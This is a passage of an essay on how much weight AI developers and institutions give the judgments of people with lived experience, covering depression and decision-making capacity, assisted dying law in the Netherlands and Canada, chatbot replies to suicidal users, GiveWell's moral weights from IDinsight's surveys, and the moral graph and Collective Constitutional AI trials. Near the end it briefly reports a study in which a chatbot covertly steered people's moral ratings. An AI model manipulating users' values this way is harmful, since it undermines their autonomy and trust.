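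A developer therefore shouldn't treat depression as a general source of insight. But these results also give little support to the view that depressed people are usually less accurate, since the students with symptoms did as well as the rest. The button-and-light task also has little to do with the judgments that matter here. Someone could be very good at it and still be wrong about whether they will feel better next year.

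### How doctors assess capacity

Doctors have long had to judge when to accept a decision from a patient whose illness may affect their thinking. In most legal systems, they ask whether the patient has decision-making capacity, meaning they can make this particular decision at this time.

The best-known criteria for the capacity to make medical decisions are four abilities that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso described in 1988. To meet them, a depressed man with kidney failure who refuses dialysis must be able to state a choice and stick to it long enough for others to act on it. He must also understand what dialysis does and what will happen without it, appreciate that these facts apply to him, and reason from them to a decision that fits what he cares about.

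Depression is more likely to affect appreciation than understanding. The man may explain correctly that dialysis keeps most patients alive, then say that it won't work for him because nothing ever does, so a test of his knowledge would miss the problem. Sullivan and Youngner (1994) make this point and also hold that a diagnosis of major depression is neither necessary nor sufficient for impaired decision-making. They think it may be right to honour a wish to die once doctors have done what they can for the depression and found the patient competent. In Appelbaum and Grisso's large 1995 study, about three quarters of the patients in hospital for depression performed adequately on all the tests of understanding, appreciation and reasoning.

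Capacity is only a minimum standard, so a developer can't use it to decide how much weight to give someone's judgment. It gives the man the right to refuse dialysis even if his reasons are bad, but it doesn't mean that he is right about dialysis, still less that other patients should do the same. In Coyne's terms, capacity gives him authority over his own treatment but adds little to his testimony as evidence. A person who lacks capacity for one decision may also be an excellent witness to something else, such as how a ward treats its patients.

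### Assisted dying for mental illness

The Netherlands and Canada have had to decide whether doctors can tell a settled wish to die from a symptom of mental illness. The Dutch judge each case individually, while Canada bars assisted dying for anyone whose only condition is a mental illness.

Under Dutch law, a doctor may end a patient's life if the request is voluntary and well considered and the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. Doctor and patient must also agree that there is no reasonable alternative, so a patient who refuses a promising treatment will usually not qualify. An independent doctor must see the patient first. Review committees check every case afterwards, and in psychiatric cases they expect an independent psychiatrist to have seen the patient too.

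Doctors reported two psychiatric euthanasia cases in 2011, 138 in 2023 and 219 in 2024. In 2025 the number fell to 174, about 1.7% of all euthanasia reports, according to the health minister, Hermans (2026), in *Aanbieding RTE jaarverslag 2025*. Nineteen of these patients were under 30, compared with 30 such patients in 2024, and the committees found no fault with any of the 19 cases. The committees warn in their annual report (the RTE report) that it doesn't include refused requests, which may outnumber those that doctors grant. We therefore know how many people convinced their doctors, but not how many others had a wish to die that passed or that doctors took to be a symptom.

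Canada allows medical assistance in dying for people with a "grievous and irremediable" condition, including some who are not close to death. Parliament temporarily excluded mental illness in 2021 and has twice extended the exclusion, which now ends on 17 March 2027 unless Parliament acts. The Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying (2026) heard 44 witnesses and recommended in June, in *Medical Assistance in Dying and Mental Disorder as the Sole Underlying Medical Condition*, that the exclusion continue indefinitely. The three senators who dissented, Moodie, Wallin and Wells (2026), called the committee's process flawed in their *Dissenting Report* and wanted the government to ask the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

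The government followed the committee's recommendation. According to the Department of Justice's *Bill C-41* (2026), the bill would remove the end date and stop a patient with both a physical and a mental illness from using the mental illness to meet any part of the definition. The bill is not yet law. In November, MPs voted 225 to 89 to send it to committee, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026).

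Canadian psychiatrists had prepared for the opposite outcome. In March the Canadian Psychiatric Association published guidance for doctors who assess these requests. Doctors were to establish whether a request was a result of acute distress, a symptom of a psychiatric condition or a reasoned wish to die because of suffering. They were to check medical records, ask about earlier suicidal behaviour, talk to relatives and find out why the patient had not tried standard treatments. They were not to assess anyone in an acute crisis.

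Critics told the committee that this describes a process but not how to tell the answers apart. The psychiatrist K. Sonu Gaind argued that the distinction is impossible to make because the hardships behind many requests are also the risk factors for suicide. The medical head of Canada's suicide helpline reported that 74% of callers who mentioned assisted dying had thought about suicide in the previous two days, compared with 48% of other callers. This doesn't prove Gaind right, since people who want to die for considered reasons may well also think about suicide, and helpline callers are not a representative sample.

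People with mental illness disagreed about whether the law should allow them assisted death. The psychologist Margaret McKinnon, who has had depression since she was 12, spoke against it. In the committee's *Evidence* (2026), she describes wanting to die for several years despite continuous treatment. She believes she would have chosen assisted death if the law had allowed it. She later recovered, but she relapsed last year and was shocked by how quickly the wish to die returned and how final it felt. John Scully, whose statement an advocacy group read to the committee, wants the law to allow assisted death. He wrote that he had been ill for 30 years, had been in seven psychiatric hospitals and had tried every treatment without benefit.

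As with Levi and Améry, giving extra weight to sufferers' testimony would not settle the disagreement between McKinnon and Scully. Both may be right about themselves, since McKinnon's illness turned out to be treatable and Scully's may not be.

### When calling it despair is the prejudice

Calling someone's view a product of despair can be a way to avoid listening to it. A doctor might conclude that a woman is too ill to judge because she says her life isn't worth living, then dismiss what she says because she is too ill to judge. The doctor would believe her about her life only if she said it was going well. This would be what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, and it is close to the mistake Barnes thinks philosophers make about disabled people who say they are content.

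People can also respond differently to the same opinion depending on who holds it. Vinding argues that nothing can outweigh the most extreme suffering, and his readers answer with counterexamples. If a woman in a psychiatric ward said the same thing, many people would want her medication adjusted. Her illness may have caused her opinion, but Vinding's opinion has causes too, and we can't tell from either set of causes whether the opinion is true.

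The Canadian Psychiatric Association's *CPA statement on release of AMAD report on mental illness* makes the legal version of this complaint, saying that mental disorder alone "must not be used as a proxy for incapacity". The psychiatrist Mona Gupta asked the committee why a person who has been suicidal may receive assistance in dying if they also have a physical illness, but not if they have only a mental one. If suicidal feelings made the request unreliable, they should do so in both cases. Under Bill C-41, the mental illness is irrelevant to eligibility in both cases, which answers part of her question, but the patient with a physical illness could still qualify because of that illness.

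This complaint shows that we need more evidence than a judgment's bleakness to conclude that depression distorted it. Depression may still distort some judgments, as it seems to have done for some of Ganzini and colleagues' patients.

### Tests that ignore the conclusion

A judgment that is only a symptom of depression should come and go with the illness, and arguments and facts should have little effect on it. Anyone can look for this evidence without first deciding whether the judgment is right.

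The simplest check is to ask the person again at different times. If someone says in March, June and October that an hour of panic is worse than a week of back pain, the answer probably doesn't depend on a passing mood. People should answer without seeing their earlier answers, or they may repeat themselves to seem consistent. But stability alone is weak evidence that a judgment is sound, since McKinnon's wish to die lasted for years and prejudices can last a lifetime.

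A better check is to compare the same person's answers when they are ill and when they have improved. If a judgment survives recovery, depression probably wasn't sustaining it. If it disappears, it depended on mood, but that doesn't show which mood was misleading. Research on empathy gaps suggests that people who feel well may underestimate what they went through. The check should apply to cheerful judgments too, since someone in a manic episode may be certain that a risky plan will work. A developer who tested only gloomy opinions would be judging opinions by their content.

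When people answer differently while ill and while well, asking about something with a known outcome can often show which answer was wrong. Suppose 20 people with recurrent depression answer two questions during an episode and again between episodes. Asked how bad a day of severe depression is, they average 9 out of 10 while ill and 7 while well. Asked how likely they are to feel much better within a year, they average 5% while ill and 60% while well. A year after the episode, 11 of the 20 (55%) feel much better. Their forecasts while ill were far too low, so a developer should use the ones they made while well. But this doesn't show that 9 was too high. They gave that rating while feeling what they were rating, and a developer who threw out all the answers they gave while ill because of the bad forecasts would lose the best evidence in the set.

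The remaining check is whether the person understands the alternatives. A developer can ask them to describe what else could happen, estimate how often a treatment works and give the best argument against their own view. The 11 patients whose preferences changed in Ganzini and colleagues' study would probably have done badly, since they misjudged the risks and benefits of treatment. People can pass without finding the alternatives attractive. Someone may know that a drug helps four patients in ten and still think it isn't worth the side effects. This check favours educated and articulate people, so people should be able to pass it in plain words or with someone's help.

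Even together, these checks would sometimes fail. From the outside, McKinnon in her worst years looked much like Scully does now. McKinnon's wish was stable, years of treatment had not removed it, and as a clinical psychologist she knew more about the alternatives than most doctors do. She misjudged her own chance of recovery, and no one at the time could have given her the true figure. Several witnesses told the committee that psychiatrists cannot reliably identify an illness that will never respond to treatment.

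That objection is serious for a law on assisted dying, because no one can correct the mistake later. A developer who gives too much weight to a depressed annotator's rating does some harm, but can collect the rating again and retrain the model. The developer can therefore reasonably accept testimony that wouldn't be good enough for a doctor deciding whether to end a life.

### Who sets the standard for replies to people in crisis

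AI companies already have to decide which judgments to trust when they train chatbots to reply to suicidal users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people.

The same announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and general practitioners helped set OpenAI's standard. They wrote model answers, helped define what a bad reply is and rated the chatbot's replies. On suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The announcement doesn't mention a comparable role for people who have been suicidal. The clinicians agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time, so the result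 depended partly on which of them rated a reply.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a wider group in *Protecting the well-being of our users*. The company had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts to advise on how Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, should respond. Anthropic did not say how it would combine their advice or handle disagreements between the clinicians and those with personal experience. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses one point on which they might disagree. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. If someone's life is in danger, Claude should always give basic safety information or point to emergency services.

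That rule gives users authority over ordinary conversations about sadness but not over conversations in a crisis. Doctors treat capacity in roughly the same way, but they can examine the patient, while Claude has only what the user types. The rule also leaves the hardest judgment, what counts as a sign of risk, to whoever trains the model to recognise one. The users Tang and colleagues interviewed would probably want a say in that judgment, since some of them had found referrals frightening or useless.

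People who have been suicidal can tell a developer how a reply sounded to them at the time, and which replies made them close the chat. For that purpose, it matters little whether their judgment of their own future was distorted. But those who join an advisory panel are likely to have recovered and feel able to talk, and Ruttan and colleagues' results suggest that some of them may be impatient with users who are not coping. A developer could reduce this problem by including people who still have episodes and asking them, between episodes, to comment on notes they made during one. Asking people in the middle of a crisis to rate chatbot replies would be dangerous and wrong.

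The Dutch psychiatrist Sisco van Veen told the Canadian committee that patients with lasting suicidal thoughts mostly want to talk to someone about their wish to die, and don't want a doctor to act on it at once. If the same is true of people who write to chatbots, a reply that only gives a phone number may end the conversation they were hoping for. Former patients are well placed to judge which replies would have kept them talking. But to learn whether those replies also keep people alive, a company would have to find out what happened to its users afterwards.

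## Aid recipients: GiveWell's weights for lives and income

Organisations that consult several groups, as Anthropic did about suicidal users, rarely publish a rule for combining the answers. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends the most cost-effective charities it finds, is an exception. Its recommendations depend on how it weighs saving lives against raising incomes, so in 2019 it paid for a survey of people in extreme poverty. It then published how much their answers changed its weights, and why they didn't change them more. These weights affect many people, since GiveWell directed about $427 million to aid programmes in 2025 (GiveWell, 2026).

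### Comparing a life with a doubled income

GiveWell expresses its moral weights in units, each equal to the good done by doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell (2025) values averting the death of a five-year-old at 134 units, of a 40-year-old at 86 and of a newborn at 84. Saving one five-year-old therefore counts as much as doubling the consumption of 134 people for a year.

Changing the weights can change which programmes get funded. GiveWell gives the example of a life-saving programme that looks ten times as cost-effective as handing out cash, and an income programme that looks six times as cost-effective. If GiveWell gave doubling a person's consumption a weight of 2 instead of 1, the income programme's score would double to 12. The life-saving programme's score would also rise to 12, because healthier children tend to earn more later.

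Until 2019, GiveWell relied on its staff's median answer, which was 48 for the death of a child under five and 85 for anyone older. But the staff knew little about recipients' lives, and the weights could shift when staff joined or left. So GiveWell hired the research organisation IDinsight to question people similar to those its charities help.

### The questions IDinsight asked

IDinsight's results come from 1,820 people in two areas of Kenya and two of Ghana. Community leaders helped to identify poor households, according to Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*. The respondents lived on an average of about $300 a year, and more than half could not read and write.

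Respondents first imagined a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut this to 15. They said how much they would pay for the medicine, in instalments, for themselves or for one of their children. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) reports an average of about $204 for a child under five and $169 for anyone older. The medicine would save one life for every 200 people who took it, so the researchers multiplied these amounts by 200 to get about $40,800 and $33,800 per life. They then divided by $286, the estimated cost of doubling one person's consumption for a year, and got moral weights of 143 and 118.

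Respondents also chose between programmes for their community. Programme A might save six young children and give $1,000 each to five families, while programme B saves five children and gives $1,000 each to ten families. Someone who picks A thinks saving one more child is worth more than $5,000 in cash for other people. The interviewers then increased the number of families offered cash to see whether the respondent would switch. This method gave weights of 318 for young children and 167 for everyone else.

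Both methods produced values for a life well above the staff's figures. Both also valued young children's lives most, whereas the staff had valued an older person's life at nearly twice a young child's. When respondents chose between saving people of different ages, many picked the younger group every time, and the statistical model produced a negative value for people over 40. Redfern and colleagues don't take that literally, since nothing in the interviews suggested that respondents thought older people's lives had negative value. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) quotes a 52-year-old Ghanaian farmer, under the name Attah, who said that people in their fifties "are close to their grave".

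### People who refused to trade lives for cash

When choosing between saving children's lives and giving cash, 54% of respondents switched between the two at some point and 8% always chose the cash. The other 38% always chose to save more lives, even when the alternative was $10 million in transfers. The researchers could tell only that this last group valued a life at more than the largest offer.

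The average of such answers depends on how the question is asked, even if nobody's views change. Suppose 62 of 100 people value a life at 100 doublings of consumption, and the other 38 say that no amount would be enough. The average value of a life is then infinite. If the researchers instead asked what fraction of a life one doubling is worth, the 62 would say a hundredth and the 38 would say zero. The average would be 0.0062, which makes a life worth about 161 doublings. The median gives 100 doublings either way, but it ignores how strongly the refusers feel, and it would be infinite if they were the majority.

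IDinsight kept the refusers in its analysis. Its model assumed that all respondents had the same preferences, and found the exchange rate between lives and cash that best fitted their first three choices. Redfern and colleagues admit that this method is less reliable when many people never switch. The estimate of about $91,000 per young child's life had a standard error of $44,000, so the true figure could plausibly be from $5,000 to $178,000.

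The estimates also differed greatly between the two countries. In Ghana, where 52% refused to switch, the estimate was about $201,000, or a moral weight of 702. In Kenya, where 24% refused, it was $14,500, or a weight of 51, almost the same as the one GiveWell's staff had chosen. Both estimates are extremely imprecise, but they show how much the "recipients' view" depended on the refusers.

Some people refused because they thought life had a value that no money could match. Others distrusted cash. Patience, another Ghanaian respondent, expected families to waste it on alcohol and food, and thought she would be tempted to do the same. In GiveWell's podcast episode *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, Adam Salisbury says that people in trials spent large cash transfers mostly on food and home improvements, and very little on things like alcohol. Patience was right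 about the food, but few people would call that waste. These findings give GiveWell good reason to discount her prediction about alcohol, but not the belief that life has no price. A respondent's choice between two programmes doesn't show whether it came from that belief or from distrust of cash.

### GiveWell's doubts about the answers

GiveWell's main worry was that the questions were too hard. Only 34% of respondents recognized at the first attempt that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than a risk of 2 in 1,000, although most did after one or two explanations. For the medicine questions, the researchers used only the answers of the 62% who had passed some easier tests. That made the results more reliable but probably left out many of the people with the least schooling.

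The amount people would pay also depended little on the size of the benefit. In an earlier pilot, making an imaginary vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled that amount. Someone who would pay $200 to lower a risk by 5 in 1,000 seems to value a life at $40,000. If they would pay $400 for a reduction 30 times as large, that value falls to about $2,700. The researchers' choice of risk could therefore affect the result more than the respondents' beliefs.

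Respondents may also have wanted to avoid seeming callous. People in poor countries often pay little for preventive medicine, which suggests they value health less than the respondents' answers imply, though they may underestimate how well the medicine works.

These objections would apply whatever the respondents had concluded. GiveWell (2020) also objects to the conclusion itself, calling the valuations above $10 million "an extraordinary result without extraordinary evidence". It argues that if these valuations were accurate, governments in poorer countries should be acting very differently. But governments can be wrong about what poor people's lives are worth, and there would be little point in paying for a survey that could only confirm existing policy.

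### How much the survey counted

GiveWell decided separately how to weigh lives against income and how to weigh lives at different ages. In the first decision, it did not publish a fixed share for the survey. It raised its weights for lives from 48 and 85 to 100 for everyone, and said that the survey and other arguments for valuing health more were both reasons for the increase.

IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* gives central estimates halfway between the results of its two methods, equivalent to weights of about 230 for young children and 142 for older people. GiveWell would have reached the same result, about 100 for both groups, if it had averaged those estimates with its staff's old figures and counted the estimates for a little over a quarter of the average. GiveWell did not calculate it this way, and chose a round number partly to show how uncertain it was.

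GiveWell did give each source a fixed share of the weight when it valued lives at different ages. In 2020 it surveyed about 70 of its largest donors and gave their answers 60% of the weight. It gave 10% to the views of one employee, which were close to the staff median. The remaining 30% went to years of life lost, a standard measure of how much longer a person would have lived. GiveWell used this measure partly as a stand-in for the IDinsight survey, whose results looked broadly similar but were too erratic to use directly. For example, respondents seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds far more than six- or nine-year-olds.

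The blend therefore did not directly include any respondent's answer about age. Even if we attribute the whole 30% to the survey, each donor counted about 50 times as much as each respondent.

GiveWell had practical reasons for using donors' answers. Donors were quick to survey and had answered questions about newborns and stillbirths, which IDinsight had not asked about. GiveWell also wanted donors to know what they were paying for. It acknowledged that the donors were mostly men and knew little about recipients' lives, but thought this mattered less for comparing ages than for comparing health with income. It also found the donors' answers the most plausible, which is a weaker reason, because favoring answers that already seem right leaves little chance of learning anything unexpected. InstructGPT's developers did much the same when they chose annotators who agreed with them.

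Publishing the shares makes such decisions easier to criticise, but the shares alone don't determine how much influence each group has. If GiveWell had given equal shares to the staff's value of 48 doublings per life and the survey's 318, averaging those two figures would have valued a life at 183 doublings. Converting them to lives per doubling before averaging would have valued a life at about 83 doublings.

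The new weights had no major effect on how GiveWell divided its recommended funding in 2019. The 2020 revision made three charities that protect children from malaria or vitamin A deficiency look 4% to 13% more cost-effective relative to cash transfers. IDinsight calculated that fully adopting its results would have substantially changed the charities' ranking in favour of those that save young children.

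IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* says the survey moved more of GiveWell's money towards health, and suggests that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations. The first claim has some support, since GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* says that the ratio of 100 to 1, which the survey helped to set, still makes it harder for income programmes to qualify. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the donors' 60%, although most foundations don't ask recipients at all.

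### Different reasons for asking, and different weights

If GiveWell aims to respect people's choices about their own lives, it should give full weight to a person's answers when only that person's life is at stake, such as how much he would pay to lower his own risk of dying. But respecting his choices doesn't give him authority over his neighbour's child, and it doesn't justify applying the average Kenyan or Ghanaian answer to a family in Nigeria. It may even be a reason to give cash, which lets each family decide whether to buy medicine, provided it is sold nearby.

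GiveWell might instead want evidence about what makes people's lives go better. The weight given to respondents' answers should then depend on what they know, and they know a lot about going hungry but much less about small probabilities. IDinsight also asked them to place their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best), and the average answer was 2.8. Doubled consumption was associated with an answer 0.4 steps higher, and having a health condition with one 0.3 steps lower. IDinsight concluded that these answers, taken alone, suggest consumption matters more to wellbeing than respondents' choices implied.

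The ladder doesn't settle how much a life is worth, because that also depends on what level of the ladder is equivalent to being dead. Suppose that doubling someone's consumption raises them by 0.4 steps for a year, and that a child whose life is saved lives another 60 years at step 2.8. If being dead is equivalent to step 0, the child gains 168 step-years, as much as 420 doublings. If it is equivalent to step 2, the child gains only 48, as much as 120 doublings. Respondents disagreed about where that level was. A farmer called James thought life on step 0 was worse than death. Tabitha, who had liver disease and put herself on step 0, thought that even someone on step 9 or 10 could have a life worse than death.

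Poor people might also have moral insight that donors lack. Attah argued for saving a sick child over a sick adult because the child can't go to anyone else for support. Donors can assess this good argument for themselves once they have heard it. Being poor doesn't obviously make someone an expert on whether lives and money can be compared at all. If GiveWell is asking for moral insight, it should give respondents' numbers about the same weight as other thoughtful people's, and pay more attention to respondents' arguments than to their average answer.

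A single share for "recipients' views" can't suit all of these purposes. A developer who gave survivors' ratings a fixed share in training would have the same problem.

### The 2025 pilots and a separate budget for income

In January 2025 GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083 to look for better methods. According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, about a tenth of the money was for reviewing research on what people's real choices reveal, and the rest was for pilots. GiveWell estimated only a 5% chance that the review would change its ratio of lives to income by more than half.

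IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports on the pilots in Kenya and India. The interviewers had respondents explain the questions back to them, gave them time to think and tried rewards to encourage honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still would not give up a child's life for any number of cash transfers, much as in the first survey. That makes confusion a less likely explanation for their refusal. Nearly everyone chose a young woman's access to family planning over cash.

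IDinsight recommended keeping the 2019 questions about what people would pay to reduce a risk. It also suggested having people discuss such choices as a group, which standpoint theorists would probably welcome. In August 2025, GiveWell was still considering how much weight to put on evidence from real choices. It does not seem to have published results from a new full survey since.

GiveWell does, however, act on a different view without blending it into the average. In June 2025 it announced a lower cost-effectiveness threshold for programmes that raise incomes. A donor who values income gains twice as much as GiveWell does should find these programmes about as good as its usual recommendations. GiveWell expected to spend about $20 million on them in 2026. A separate budget funds some programmes that people with a minority view would have chosen, while including their view in an average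 might only change the result slightly.

This budget favours income, although survey respondents generally favoured saving lives. Some respondents would still approve, including Ali, a Kenyan night guard who said that "poverty is a disease that is worse than malaria". But when IDinsight asked Ali, whose daughter had died the year before, to choose between saving a very sick child and helping the rest of the child's poor family, he chose the child.

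### Poverty and extreme suffering

IDinsight chose respondents because they were poor, not because they had suffered terribly. Some had suffered a great deal. Tabitha, for example, had recently been very sick for three weeks because she could not afford her tablets. Others, like Attah, put themselves on step 4 of the ladder and mostly wanted money to pay off debts or restart a business. The main trade-offs in the 2019 survey concerned death and money, not extreme pain, so the results can't show whether people who have been through such pain judge it better than others do.

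GiveWell's current weights also can't reflect much of what such people might say. GiveWell counts a year of illness as 2.3 units multiplied by a severity score, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Even a year of the worst possible pain therefore counts for less than doubling three people's consumption for a year. GiveWell got the 2.3 by dividing the value of averting a death by the years of life remaining, not by asking people who had been ill. A patient with cluster headache might think a year of constant attacks was far worse than being dead, but she could not express that on a scale that stops at 1, however much weight GiveWell gave her answer.

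## An AI trial: whether values drawn from experience rose without extra weight

GiveWell had to choose how much weight to give recipients' answers. A developer could avoid that choice if people recognised good judgment when they saw it, because views drawn from experience would then win support without extra weight. This seems to have happened in a trial described in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). On a question about abortion, the value most common among women who had considered having an abortion rose towards the top of a ranking in which everyone's judgment counted equally.

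The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, ran the trial with some funding from OpenAI. The researchers call their method moral graph elicitation.

### From an interview to a values card

Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion and wanted to know what to do, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and a user who asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good it was meant to protect, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it.

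The chatbot was designed to identify what people pay attention to when they make such a choice, leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend will check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation. Only the second shows what they care about, so it alone would go on a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. The researchers say 97% of participants got a card. Software merged cards that seemed to express the same value.

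One published transcript shows how a participant's limits on a value can get lost. A Christian participant began by calling abortion murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. Under her card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage Muslims or Buddhists to follow a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, and she accepted it for "fellow Christians" only. The published card doesn't mention that restriction, though the aim was to tune a single model for everybody, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial.

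### Judging which value is wiser

GPT-4 also picked pairs of values and, for each pair, wrote a story about someone who had moved from one value to the other. In one story, the narrator used to rely on discipline but felt exhausted and uninspired. A chat with a friend about astronomy then led to hours of happy research, and the narrator concluded that curiosity was the better motive. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.

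Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against other concerns. Participants thought moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom, but did not think the same of moving from curiosity to a healthy family environment, which just meant caring about something else.

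The researchers drew a link from one value to another if most readers agreed that moving from the first to the second was a gain in wisdom. They dropped a link if a substantial minority thought the move went the wrong way, which happened to two of the 71 candidates in the institute's first report. The values and links together form the moral graph.

The researchers found the winning values with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A page ranks higher if other pages link to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a high-ranking page.

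Suppose a chatbot is answering someone who has just had a frightening diagnosis, and participants propose three values: cheering the person up, giving them the facts, and asking what they want to know. Most readers think it wiser to move from cheering up to facts, and from facts to asking. Each move counts as a link to the wiser value. Nobody compares cheering up with asking. If we only count links, facts and asking tie with one each. In a simple version of PageRank, each value gets 1 point plus 85% of the points of any value that links to it. Cheering up has 1 point, facts 1.85 and asking 2.57, so asking comes first. People who preferred facts to cheering up indirectly support asking, even if they never considered it.

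This is how a value that few people thought of could rank above a popular one. Klingefjord and colleagues want this to happen because they think averages and popularity contests select "the fat middle of wisdom". But the ranking can depend heavily on a single link. If readers had reversed their judgment of the move from facts to asking, facts would have had 2.7 points and asking only 1.

### What happened to "Informed Autonomy"

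The trial recruited 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes. The participants' answers produced 85 values and 100 links between those values, only 16 more than the minimum needed to join them all into one network. Each participant judged three stories, making about 1,500 judgments in total. If each judgment counted towards one link, each link had at most 15 judgments on average.

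For the abortion question, the researchers treated having considered an abortion as a sign of expertise. They had a language model check each transcript for an explicit mention of having had or considered one. It found 60 such conversations, which had produced 20 values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of the conversations. As the researchers added more links, this value rose to the top under PageRank, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly.

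Klingefjord and colleagues write in their abstract that the process "often" brings such expert values to the top, but they document the rise of only this one. About 13 of the 60 conversations (22%) led to it. The other 47 or so led to 19 other values, and they don't report how those ranked. The participant with the "Religious Adherence" card would probably count as experienced too, and looking back had turned her against abortion. As with McKinnon and Scully on assisted dying, people with relevant experience disagreed, and the trial tracked only the most popular of their views.

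"Informed Autonomy" may not have come from experience. The paper doesn't report how many people who had never considered an abortion also arrived at it. Helping someone make their own informed choice is a common enough ideal in America that it could have been popular with them too. The researchers could have tested this by tracking the favourite value of the participants without the experience. If that value had risen just as far, the rise of "Informed Autonomy" would be evidence about PageRank, not about experience.

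The yes-or-no question also sorted people by what they chose to mention. A woman who had considered an abortion but preferred not to tell a chatbot would have counted as inexperienced. The researchers didn't ask how distressing the decision had been. Because it is agonising for only some women, the result is about familiarity with a decision and provides little evidence about extreme suffering.

### The influence of GPT-4

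GPT-4 conducted the interviews, chose which values to compare and wrote the stories. For each story, it first worked out what the two values had in common, then what the narrator had come to understand. This made the comparison easier for participants to understand, but it also meant that they were judging a short argument for the change. GPT-4 could surely have written an equally good story about someone who learned that curiosity is useless without discipline.

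People may also be too easily impressed by how language models write about ethics. In an experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that experiment, attributes the preference to style. The interviews could also have influenced people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot asked people for the reasons behind their moral ratings and steered them towards a different rating without openly requesting one. Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot was meant to draw out people's values without changing them, but the newer result shows that a conversation of this general kind can do both.

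Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say more work is needed on whether a convincing story can sway participants. Researchers could test this by writing two versions of each story, with the change in values going in opposite directions, and giving each version to half the readers. If most readers approve of the change whichever way it goes, they are responding to the writing.

The researchers also suggest replacing GPT-4's stories with real ones from users' conversations. This would especially help with the question of testimony. In the trial, a reader who had never considered an abortion read GPT-4's account of an imaginary person whose values had changed, rather than an account from a woman who had considered one.

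### Whether people can recognise wisdom they haven't lived

The institute says in its first report that the trial shows people can judge gains in wisdom "even outside their own experience". Its evidence is that participants mostly agreed on which way the links should go. The researchers also showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place. But participants could agree on the links and be content with the outcome while sharing the same mistake.

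Whether outsiders can recognise what someone has learned probably depends on what it is. A woman who has been through the decision might point out that a girl told to talk to her pastor may fear he will tell her parents. In cases like this, experience helps people find a reason, but others can see its force once they hear it.

It is harder when the lesson is how bad something feels. Suppose a patient with cluster headache used to think that a chatbot should calm people down during an attack, and now thinks it should treat every attack as an emergency. A reader who pictures an ordinary headache may conclude that the patient has become less wise. If some experiences are transformative in L. A. Paul's sense, no story can fully correct that picture. Research on empathy gaps suggests that many readers would make the same mistake, so the patient's value would rank too low in the graph. Patients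 who disagreed could at best get a link dropped, if enough of them were among its readers.

The people who have suffered most might be missing from the trial's sample, since random samples often miss people with rare experiences, and PageRank can't raise a value that no one has put forward.

Researchers could test this directly by comparing the judgments of people who have had an experience with those of people who haven't. If the two groups drew different links, we would know that outsiders were missing something or that the experience had distorted people's judgment. For an experience that many people will have anyway, such as major surgery, the same people could judge the stories before and after it. The abortion result doesn't include either comparison.

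### Collective Constitutional AI

Klingefjord and colleagues present their method as an improvement on an earlier attempt to let the public shape a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 proposals, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on the winning rules.

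*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, but the scoring gave minorities some protection. Software split the voters into two groups, putting people with similar opinions together. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of a group of 700 and 40% of a group of 300 agree, 78.5% of all voters are in favour, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. The lowest score on the final list was about 0.72.

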